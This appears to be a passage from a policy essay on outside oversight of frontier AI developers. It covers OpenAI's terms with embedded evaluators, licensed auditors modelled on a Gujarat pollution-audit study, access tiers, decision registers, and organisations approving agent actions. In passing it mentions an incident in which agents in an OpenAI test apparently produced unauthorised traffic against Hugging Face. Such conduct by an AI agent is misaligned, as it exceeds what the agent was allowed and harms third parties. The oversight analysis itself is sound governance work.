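Publication terms vary and have not moved steadily in one direction. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI, after reviewing a report on one of its models, had asked for the removal of a reference to an unpublished draft, so readers knew roughly what was missing. For the pilot in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own.

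Apollo got better terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

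A dispute between Apollo and OpenAI would end in a public note rather than a ruling. That has some value, since a report full of refused attestations would embarrass OpenAI. But OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and readers would struggle to judge whether those reasons were justified.

Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and often approves the individual researchers. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, so it is hardly neutral, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Tomek Korbak makes a similar complaint, accusing OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him and two other safety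 employees. He also has a grievance, but his job put him in an unusually good position to know what the investigators needed to see.

Embedded assessors partly address the problem of a developer judging its own product. They can catch a weak test or a bad inference that OpenAI's staff missed, as METR and Redwood did over the summer. But as thezvi notes, none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the question California has put before a court. They also don't review who gets into Daybreak.

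### Auditors the developer doesn't choose

OpenAI picked its four assessors and can decide whether to invite them back. A system of licensed auditors could change that. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the required results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the idea has had at least one supporter in the industry it would regulate.

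If companies could choose among licensed regulators, they might choose the most lenient. A similar problem arose in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. For a random half of several hundred plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

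An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily, and licensing can make auditors more independent. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because nobody has developed a method for it. A second technician can measure the same chimney again, but two capable teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive and both have reasonable evidence. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

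### Public decisions and public records

Even after an honest audit, a model's developer still chooses who can use it. Toh and Jain would have public bodies set the rules for that choice. In their scheme, an independent evaluator would assess a system's capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest result on any of these would determine the system's tier. A homework tutor that could also write advanced exploits would therefore count as a frontier system, and only vetted organisations could use it.

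They compare having an independent evaluator assign the tiers with two alternatives. Developers assign them now and can do so quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Thresholds set by legislators have more authority but tend to be crude and out of date. An independent evaluator is a sensible compromise, though it would have to work fast to keep up with companies that release a new model every month or two.

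If a public agency also decided individual applications, a refused applicant in most democracies could demand reasons and go to court. This would help the Kenyan electricity company more if the agency were Kenyan, because an American agency would answer to American courts and politicians and might well put American grids first. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers communicate. Companies follow those rules because their equipment wouldn't otherwise work with anyone else's. A developer that ignored an access tier wouldn't have that problem, and might gain customers.

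Rosenbacke and colleagues start with a smaller step that a company could take alone, which is to keep a record of each important decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still reverse it. Afterwards it would add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary that named the person responsible but protected those who had objected.

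Such a register would have been useful in May, when OpenAI's engineers saw the unauthorised traffic, because someone would have had to put their name to the decision to continue testing. The register could also cover access. Anthropic could publish how many organisations it had refused, on what grounds, and how often it reversed a refusal after a complaint, without naming the organisations.

The weakness is that the company would both keep the register and decide how to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a record makes somebody answerable but does not by itself correct anything. They want a contract, and eventually a law, to give the outside supervisor authority to stop a system. They reasonably argue that nobody knows whether that authority works in practice until it has been used, so they would also require the company to test it under observation.

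### The last word on an action

Wang would leave developers in charge of how much a model can do but give the organisation using it the final say over each important action. A bank would decide whether an agent may move a customer's money, and a hospital would decide whether it may change a prescription. Software would check the action against the organisation's policy, obtain any approval needed, and keep proof of both. Wang designed and promotes such a system, but the argument does not depend on that design.

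This would help where the developer does not know local conditions. In the Nairobi example, the clinic would decide who approves a triage suggestion and could keep the same records if its software supplier moved to another model. It would not help an organisation that cannot get access to the model, because that organisation would have no actions to approve.

Wang justifies the arrangement by saying that the organisation that acts also bears the consequences, but often it bears only some of them. If a clinic makes a bad triage decision, it may lose a lawsuit, but the patient may die. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon would make the final decision on using Claude for surveillance, although the people under surveillance would bear many of the consequences. In July, OpenAI was both the developer of the agents and the organisation using them, so Wang's rule would have confirmed its authority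 over the test and given Hugging Face none.
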